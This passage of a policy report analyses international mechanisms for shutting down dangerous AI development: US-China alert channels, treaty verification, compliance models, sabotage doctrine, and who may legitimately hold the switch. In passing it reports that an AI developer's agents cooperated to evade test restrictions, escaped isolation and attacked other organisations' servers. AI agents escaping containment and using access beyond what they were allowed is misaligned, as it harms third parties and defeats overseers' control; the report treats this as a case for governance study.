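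Bessent added on 10 November that each government would alert the other to serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes describes the alerts as covering a government's own models. But the published statements do not oblige either side to report any particular event. They also do not define a serious incident, name the people who would staff the channel or explain what should follow an alert.

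It is therefore unclear whether either 2026 incident would have qualified. In July, an American company's agents attacked another company's servers. In the Medicare case, a bilateral alert would have gone to the Chinese government, but the damaged system belonged to the Australian government.

Neither government can use the channel to order a halt, inspect a laboratory or make the other reply. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The closest precedent is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and it led in 1987 to permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. In 2013 the two governments extended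 the centres' work to cyber incidents.

China's record with hotlines is less encouraging. It suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November this year to discuss better crisis communication, but announced no specific agreement.

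Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that the written statements do not mention this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that AI should remain under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Without a definition of human involvement or a way to monitor it, states could hardly use a breach of the agreement to trigger a shutdown.

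The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No account of its outcome seems to have appeared by early December. A vote on shutdowns looks far off in any case. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

### What the security experts proposed

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more specific proposals, published in early September by two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

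Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different practices. He further proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

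Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which are designed to prevent a war rather than to stop AI development. But agreed red lines would also make good shutdown triggers, because key holders would only have to establish that an AI system had attacked a listed target, without also arguing about whether the attack was serious enough.

Speed would still be a problem. The experts warn that a government might have minutes to judge whether its rival had attacked. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy-balloon dispute of February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days or longer.

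### Ways to act sooner

Before the next incident, states could agree on reporting thresholds, give a technical panel standing powers, allow automatic short holds, and run drills. The two cases of 2026 provide a rough test of each change.

**Agreed thresholds.** A treaty could list events that a developer must report at once, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should be isolated. OpenAI staff saw something like this around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule would need careful wording, because other agents were using the internet with permission at the time. Staff would also have to recognise a reportable event. In early July, the people in charge of incident response at OpenAI did not understand why the message board mattered.

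The reporting deadline also matters. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. With a 15-day limit running from the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have heard about it by 3 July instead of on 10 September, but only if OpenAI had noticed it by then.

Governments could appoint a technical panel in advance and give its experts the right to enter any laboratory and question its staff. The outside researchers in the Hugging Face case needed only six days on site. A panel that started on 21 July might have produced its first findings by the end of the month, almost four weeks before the published reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR warns that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but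 says a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

Between 16 and 20 July, the panel would not have known which laboratory to visit, though it could have asked every major developer to search its records. In the Medicare case, the panel would have had nothing to investigate until September unless it routinely reviewed developers' logs.

The panel would need specialists from each side. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process".

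Certain alerts could automatically pause a training run or test briefly without waiting for a vote, much as two states could order a short stop under the rule described earlier. OpenAI tried something similar when it took Artifactory offline on 5 July. It repaired the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but its engineers had not recognised that the agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. The next day, the agents got out through another flaw.

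A fourteen-day hold starting on 5 July would have lasted until 19 July and probably prevented the break-in, which began on 11 July. If the hold had started with the 27 June alert, it would have expired the day the break-in began. A treaty could therefore require investigators to report before a hold ends. For Medicare, only a hold triggered by the intrusion itself would have come in time.

False alarms would also trigger many automatic holds. The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many computers for open connections. Security teams see many port sweeps, and developers who had to stop for each one might make their monitoring less sensitive.

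**Drills.** Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". An exercise could start with an attack by unidentified agents and require companies and governments to find the operator. The company with the stolen passwords and the company whose agents had used them were in contact on 16 July but did not make the connection until 20 July. Practice in comparing such details might have saved them a few days.

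Drills would have helped Australia less. A drill could establish which official in Canberra a company should call, but the company would still have to discover the intrusion first. A drill confined to the United States and China would not include Australia.

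## Whether states would join and obey

A government would have to decide whether to join a shutdown mechanism and, later, whether to obey an order to stop. Joining is easier, because a government can sign a treaty while privately intending to ignore an inconvenient order. It also signs without knowing how advanced its laboratories will be when an order arrives. A government might join because it expects a close race, and then receive the order just as its own developers pull ahead.

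### When obeying pays

Suppose a council has ordered two rival countries to stop a kind of training run. One has stopped, and the other is deciding whether to continue in secret. Continuing would gain it 10 points. If inspectors catch it, it will keep that gain but lose 20 points in penalties. It may also believe that continuing adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100 points, an average loss of 5 points. The table shows its expected gain or loss from continuing.

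| What the government believes | Inspectors catch 1 cheat in 10 | Inspectors catch 6 cheats in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no danger to itself | +8 | −2 |
| The danger is real and shared | +3 | −7 |

Even the worried government continues if inspections are weak, while both governments obey if inspections are good, but only because the penalty is heavy. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 20, the worried government would still come out 2 points ahead by continuing under good inspections, and the unworried one 7 points ahead.

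A government that believes strongly enough in the danger would obey without inspectors. If it thinks continuing adds a 15% chance of disaster, it expects to lose 5 points by continuing, even if nobody can catch it. But it has to believe that the disaster would reach its own country. Officials who think only other countries are careless enough to lose control of AI belong in the top row of the table.

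### A model of two rival blocs

In an appendix to their report on flexHEGs, the proposed processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two equal blocs. Each bloc either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once a bloc discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without restrictions. The model has four quantities:

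- U(C) is the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a bloc values winning half as much again as keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the first bloc to cheat wins the race. It is close to 0.5 if the other bloc notices quickly, and higher if the cheat can build up a lead.

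Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if cheating first is worth less than keeping it:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) might be at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. Their figure for U(W) is a compromise between a value of 2 to 10, for a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and a value near 1, for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has. They base P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because a race without any coordination would presumably be more dangerous.

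With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the first bloc to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that inspectors using flexHEGs could probably detect a violation before the cheater's chance of winning got that high. But if U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, only slightly better than even.

Even a bloc that is certain to win does worse by cheating if a catastrophe is likely enough. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at a P(doom) of 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 33% rather than 67% when U(W) is 1.5, and 75% rather than 25% when U(W) is 4. The printed formula therefore makes an agreement look safer than it is for states that badly want to win.

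The inequality also assumes that the other bloc keeps the agreement. The next table shows one bloc's payoffs if the first to cheat has a 60% chance of winning and two blocs that cheat at the same time race on equal terms.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc complies | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Bloc cheats | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt because each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by cheating if the other cheats. Here a bloc should comply unless it thinks there is more than a 58% chance that its rival is cheating. If the first to cheat has a 70% chance of winning, the agreement still passes Aarne and Petrie's test, but a bloc should cheat if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival is cheating. Suspicion alone could therefore break up an agreement that counts as stable under the test.

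The same model can describe the decision to join, except that the blocs start from unequal positions. Aarne and Petrie say that even a bloc with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. With their own example values, it would stay out, because that would be worth 1.08, which is 0.08 more than joining. It would join if it put P(doom) above about 17%, or if the weaker bloc offered concessions to cover the 0.08 difference.

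### Watching the chips or locking them

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, flexHEGs only report what the chips are doing. A bloc can still break the rules, but its rival notices quickly and can respond, which keeps the violator's chance of winning near 50%. But both blocs own large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch all of them to forbidden work at once, and the race might be more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. Fear of such a race might also help hold the agreement together.

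In the second kind, the chips block forbidden work. Cheating is harder, but a bloc that gets around the controls gains more, because its rival's chips are still locked. Its advantage grows slowly if it has to unlock each device by hand, but a software flaw might let it unlock huge numbers of chips almost at once. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make states reluctant to sign. States may therefore be less willing to join a mechanism whose shutdown orders are hard to disobey.

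They admit that the model is simple. It treats defeat by a rival state as no better than human extinction, though most governments would prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%. The model also allows only full compliance or full betrayal, whereas a real government might refuse one inspection or do a little private research on defeating the chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive small violations if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, but discovering one secret data centre would make everybody wonder whether there were others.

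### Ways to refuse, and the replies

A state that did not want to stop could defy the order openly, hide a data centre, use unregistered chips, move the work to a country outside the treaty, or withdraw. The MIRI agreement, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would jointly administer a halt on large training runs, includes provisions to address each of these.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues say that sites with the equivalent of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips are conspicuous because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet under their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, and 100 would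 reach it in four months. A small hidden site could therefore exceed the limit, but not by much, since a run 100 times larger than the limit would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

To deal with unregistered chips, members would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared site. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Tracking them is feasible largely because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. But China is developing its own supply chain, and inspectors there would depend on the government's cooperation.

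Once the United States and China had both approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until it did, officials from other member countries could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the inspectors would need the host's approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

People who work on a secret project might be a better source of information about it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak.

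Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, which would make it harder to move forbidden work there. This restriction would also give reluctant states a reason to join, because members could buy chips freely. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would be watching. Taiwan is an awkward case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

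A state might join to build up its chip industry and then leave. The agreement therefore requires the Council's consent before one member sells chipmaking machines to another, and lets the Council cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. Some critics would also destroy the existing chips. A country that left would then need perhaps a decade to rebuild, giving the others much more time to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI.

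If a state openly defied the agreement, the other members could punish it without first having to detect a violation. They would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could disrupt the state's AI project themselves, using force as a last resort.

### The risk of war

Penalties of this kind might work against a small country that depends on trade and imported chips, but they would be much weaker against the United States or China. Sanctions on either would badly hurt the countries imposing them, and an attack on a data centre in either could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues list war among the dangers of unrestrained AI development, so an agreement enforced this way might cause one of the disasters it is meant to prevent.

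Data centres can probably be disabled without much harm to the people nearby, and gathering chips at known sites makes the threat of attack more credible. Neither reduces the risk of retaliation. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would probably have stopped its project already, so a government that is attacked probably doesn't believe this and would see the attack as unprovoked.

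Scher and colleagues would reply that the alternative is worse, since they regard one superintelligence built anywhere as comparable to an all-out nuclear war. That argument persuades only governments that already share their estimate of the danger, and the threat of force gives the others a reason not to sign.

### Sabotage without an agreement

States that cannot agree on a shutdown may still try to stop one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

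Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke sabotage and how the sabotage would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities.

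Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage option that Barnett and Scher called reckless, has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require states to sign anything or trust a council.

The main criticism is that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to a decisive lead. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that won't, and a breakthrough in method may not be visible from outside. Even OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

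Mistakes are also more dangerous under MAIM than under mutual assured destruction, because a state has to strike before the danger arrives instead of retaliating after an attack. If one case in a hundred were a real danger, and either of two rivals acted whenever it saw one, about nine in ten acts of sabotage would be responses to false alarms at the error rates used in the earlier voting examples.

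### The governments' positions

Neither of the two indispensable governments wants a joint halt. Trump spoke against global regulation at the Shenzhen summit. He has also dismissed calls for regulation at home, and Republicans in Congress have followed his lead, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The incoming Democratic Congress may pass a bill, but it cannot negotiate a treaty without the president.

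China's foreign ministry said in mid-September that Beijing saw no reason for a pause and would continue its open and inclusive development of AI, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Amodei of fearmongering that week, but this better-known reply was to his call for continued American restrictions on chip sales, not to the idea of a pause.

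Two Chinese advisers, neither speaking for the government, have since explained their objections in more detail. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

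As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That could be the basis for a joint trigger, though a much narrower one than a ceiling on training compute. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Such a trigger could therefore come too late. Gong also wanted mandatory incident reporting and asked the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident so that their new warning channel could start working.

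Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI development, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. A coalition that denied chips to outsiders would be such a bloc if it excluded China. China would find it harder to object to a coalition that it helped to run.

### What the laboratories' leaders want

The heads of the leading American laboratories are asking for a slowdown, which is much less than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing means giving developers time to make each model safe and evaluators time to check, not halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's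 chief executive, and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants American law to include a national trigger. His proposals would let authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.

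Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. Altman says OpenAI has also slowed down, which has put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies took these steps voluntarily, and each decides when to end them.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that the obstacle is mostly anxiety. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, but Americans keep finding other reasons to fear that China is catching up. If no lead feels safe, the United States will always have a reason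 to put off a joint agreement.

America's lead over China in AI may be more durable than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones. Chinese developers copy proven methods, train their models on the answers of American models and sometimes obtain American chips, so an American slowdown would slow China as well. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own developers without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing.

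China would gain less by secretly continuing AI development during a joint halt if it had no new American models to learn from. That would help the halt, but it also weakens the American case for negotiating one. The United States would still be tempted to cheat, because its developers are ahead and rely less on others' work.

Chip sales may be the hardest subject in any negotiation. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which the Chinese foreign ministry attacked in September. The MIRI agreement would approve chip sales between members by default, so China would gain access to chips that the United States now refuses to sell it. That access would give China a strong reason to join, but neither Amodei nor the Trump administration has offered such a concession.

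## Who may rightfully hold the switch

A government may obey a shutdown order because it fears inspectors will catch it if it doesn't, or because it thinks the council had the right to give the order. The second reason is more reliable, since it still applies when inspections are weak or the government thinks a particular order is mistaken.

### Legal, legitimate and accepted

A shutdown order is legal if the states it binds consented to the treaty and the council followed the treaty's rules. It is legitimate if the people it affects, including those who would have decided differently, have good reason to accept the council's decision. It is accepted if those people actually comply with it.

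An order can have one of these qualities without the others. A treaty between the United States and China could make a halt legal without giving a Kenyan doctor who lost her diagnostic software any reason to think it fair. An American president who ordered a pause now might win wide acceptance but have no statute authorizing it. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

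*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that the standards for an institution's legitimacy depend partly on which communities must accept its authority. For a shutdown body, those communities would include the companies and engineers who have to turn the machines off.

### What gives an international body the right to rule

In the best-known account, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate. They argue that many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimate authority to pass on, and that consent means little when refusing would be ruinous. This second objection would apply to a small country that joined the MIRI agreement because members would otherwise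 refuse to sell it chips.

They also reject the view that only a global democracy could be legitimate, because there is no worldwide electorate or shared public debate. Their own standard has several parts that apply to a shutdown body.

The body needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. States might have to reaffirm the treaty from time to time. Having them reaffirm the council's existence would be safer than having them reaffirm each halt, because a late vote in one parliament could then end a halt while the danger remained. Not every democracy has to agree. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a body created to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. By the same reasoning, a democracy whose own laboratory was endangering everyone could not discredit a shutdown just by opposing it. However, that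 democracy would probably deny that its laboratory was dangerous.

The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It would easily meet this standard if it froze large training runs, but might not if it switched off software that hospitals relied on, with no fallback, and refused to correct the mistake.

A shutdown council must also provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, such as separate national switches or mutual sabotage. A council with no power over the leading laboratories fails this test, even if its voting rule is fair.

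A body that holds the switch must act in line with its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. A shutdown council would have a similar problem if it halted commercial laboratories but overlooked a key holder's military project. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a body is illegitimate if its procedures predictably defeat its purpose. That counts against any council on which the states with the most dangerous laboratories hold vetoes.

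Outsiders can rarely check all this, so the last requirement is openness. The body must justify its important decisions in public and give independent groups enough information to challenge them, including decisions about whom it should answer to. If it persistently refuses, outsiders are entitled to assume the worst. A shutdown council could not publish evidence that would help attackers, but it could publish its reasons and each state's vote, and let outside experts with security clearance read the rest. The June order to Anthropic, which came without public reasons, would fail this requirement.

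Buchanan and Keohane treat the tests of rights, benefits and conduct as matters of degree. They argue that a body that fails one or two of them may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the failure.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI, grading governance arrangements from strong to failing. It rates accountability as "strained" when information depends on self-reporting, as did most of what governments learned about the July attack on Hugging Face. It rates legitimacy as failing when private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without answering to the people they affect. Voluntary pauses come close to this if companies alone decide how much danger the public should bear.

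### Where the compute is

States with little compute have little to turn off, but they would still be affected by the danger from AI and the loss of services in a shutdown. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. An explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6%, although India has more than a sixth of the world's people.

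The American share of the world's computing power is growing. The US accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the country to have 80% of the total by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026).

China's share depends heavily on what one counts. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but only about 10% of the computing power because many of its chips are weaker. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then, or roughly a third of China's total, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. ChinaTalk's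 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within a factor of ten.

### Four ways to hand out the keys

**The United States and China alone.** The two countries have about 82% of the compute and 21% of the world's people. The other 79% would have no vote on a shutdown that affected them. If both governments had to agree, either could block a shutdown. The arrangement does well on effectiveness, since it includes the states that would have to do most of the stopping, but badly on consent, because no democracy except the United States would take part. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A two-key switch would make that permanent unless the treaty provided for more members.

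**The Security Council's permanent members.** Adding Britain, France and Russia raises the share of people whose government holds a key from 21% to only about 25%, and it creates three more vetoes. India, Japan and Brazil would still hold no key. Nor would Taiwan, although one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. Using the whole Security Council would keep the five vetoes but add ten elected members and a ready legal basis, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.

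The argument for weighting seats by compute is that those who would lose the most from a shutdown should have the most votes. But the United States would effectively control the switch, because its 72% of the votes would let it carry any decision that needed a two-thirds majority and block any that needed more than 28%.

A treaty could shrink the largest voting shares by giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its compute. If nine other countries had 2% of the compute each, the United States would have 35% of the votes, China 13% and the nine together 52%. States would still argue about how much compute each one had. China would have to declare smuggled chips to get votes for them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, so three governments might claim the votes for a data centre in Malaysia that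 an American company owned and a Chinese one rented. The rule would also reward states for building the data centres that the treaty is supposed to restrain.

**A wide council with regional seats.** The test-ban treaty divides the 51 seats on its council among six regions, with seven to ten seats each. A similar AI council could give every region a vote, and under majority rule no state could block a shutdown alone. Countries without a seat at the time and people whose governments ignore them would still have no vote of their own.

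Regional seats have also produced bad results. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's former Human Rights Commission, whose 53 members came from lists put forward by regional groups. Libya chaired it in 2003. An AI treaty could avoid this by having all its members vote on each candidate. It could also borrow from the chemical weapons treaty, which as a rule reserves 16 of its council's 41 seats for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

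| Who holds the keys | Bound without a vote | Who could block a shutdown alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 79% of the world's people | Either, if both must agree |
| Security Council's permanent members | About 75% of the world's people | Any of the five |
| States, weighted by compute | States with no AI chips; those with few have almost no influence | The United States, if a shutdown needs more than 28% of the votes |
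| Wide council with regional seats | States not currently on the council | No state, under majority rule |

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, argues in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, that middle powers should pool their computing budgets and research institutions. He thinks this would give them leverage and a better claim to take part in verification.

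### From a say to a veto

The main argument against letting one state hold the switch runs like this:

1. An AI system that escapes control could seriously harm people in every country, wherever its developer is.
2. People should have a say in a decision that puts their basic interests at serious risk.
3. Whether to stop such a system is a decision of that kind.
4. If one state holds the switch alone, people elsewhere have no say.
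5. Therefore no state may rightfully hold the switch alone.

Many people doubt the first premise, but someone who thinks AI is safe could replace it with the premise that a needless shutdown could also do serious harm abroad, if hospitals or power grids relied on the model. Political theorists call the second premise the all-affected principle. Without the words "basic" and "serious", it would entitle Brazilians to vote on American interest rates.

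The fourth premise is slightly overstated, because a single government could consult others and publish its reasons. But it could stop doing so whenever it liked, so other countries would have no secure say.

The conclusion is also broader than the argument supports. A government does not normally need foreign permission to close a dangerous factory on its own soil, even if foreign customers lose a supplier. The argument applies better to the power to stop work in another country and the power to let dangerous work continue at home. Every government with a leading AI laboratory already lets such work continue without asking other countries.

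Even if everyone affected should have a say, that say need not be a veto. It could be a right to see the evidence, to speak, or to vote. Everyone cannot have a veto over both shutting the AI down and letting it run, because if one state vetoed a shutdown and another vetoed continuing, one of them would have to lose. If states could veto only one of the two, a single state could still keep everyone else exposed to the danger by blocking a shutdown, or deprive everyone else of AI by blocking its continued use. Treating people equally therefore points to a vote that no single state can decide.

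The United States and China might still get vetoes, because no worldwide halt would work without both countries. That gives them bargaining power but not a right to a veto. Under Buchanan and Keohane's exception, a council with two vetoes might be legitimate for a time if the alternative were no council, provided it had a credible plan to phase out the vetoes.

### Objections to sharing the keys

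One objection to a wide council is that states with few chips could vote away other countries' gains. They would lose something too, since their people also use AI, but they would give up much less of the profit. The best reply is that states with many chips are biased the other way, because they keep most of the profit while sharing the risk with everyone. A treaty could therefore require two majorities, one on the wide council and one among the states with the most compute. It could also make states that vote for a halt help pay for it.

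Many people in democracies would object more strongly to giving authoritarian governments power over the tools of a free society. Buchanan and Keohane's standard partly supports this objection, because under it the consent of such governments adds no legitimacy. But including these governments may be the only way to stop their laboratories, and a body that cannot do that provides much less protection. A key would also let a government help stop a system without letting it read the model's weights or choose what the model says. This reply is convincing for large training runs but much weaker for models already in use, because a government that fears free discussion might want to switch those off for reasons unrelated to safety. Democracies could reasonably insist that any order to shut down a public model have the support of most democratic members.

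The last objection is that an emergency justifies acting without anyone's consent. If an AI system were attacking power grids and only one government could stop it, few people would want that government to wait for a vote. Similarly, someone may break a neighbour's window to put out a fire, but may not stay in the house afterwards. An emergency can justify a short stop by one or two states, followed by a public explanation and a wider vote. A halt of several years needs consent because there is time to ask for it. States could also agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, so that even the first stop would rest on a kind of consent.

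### Making the order binding on a company

National laws for carrying out a council's vote matter most in the United States. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

American courts do not automatically enforce international decisions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind the Texas courts. The United States had promised in a treaty to comply with such judgments, but Congress had not passed a law to carry out that promise.

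An earlier case is closer to a shutdown vote. Members of the ozone treaty had agreed on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and an environmental group asked the federal appeals court in Washington to enforce what they had decided. The court refused in 2006. The United States had ratified the treaty, but the court thought that treating the members' later decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

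Congress would therefore have to pass a statute saying what an American official must do after a vote. The AI Kill Switch Act would not be enough as drafted, because an international decision is not among the incidents that let the Secretary act. Congress could add such a decision to the list, but to avoid the constitutional problem it might have the Secretary make a separate finding based on the council's evidence, which would give the United States a second opportunity to refuse.

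The United States has kept a way to block international inspections before. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a state refuse a challenge inspection, but the American law that implements it allows the president to deny one on national security grounds. If the owner of a site objects, inspectors also need a criminal search warrant.

A Security Council decision would have a small legal advantage, since a 1945 US law lets the president carry out the Council's economic sanctions. But Congress designed that law mainly for dealings with foreign countries, and it would be poorly suited to stopping a training run in Texas.

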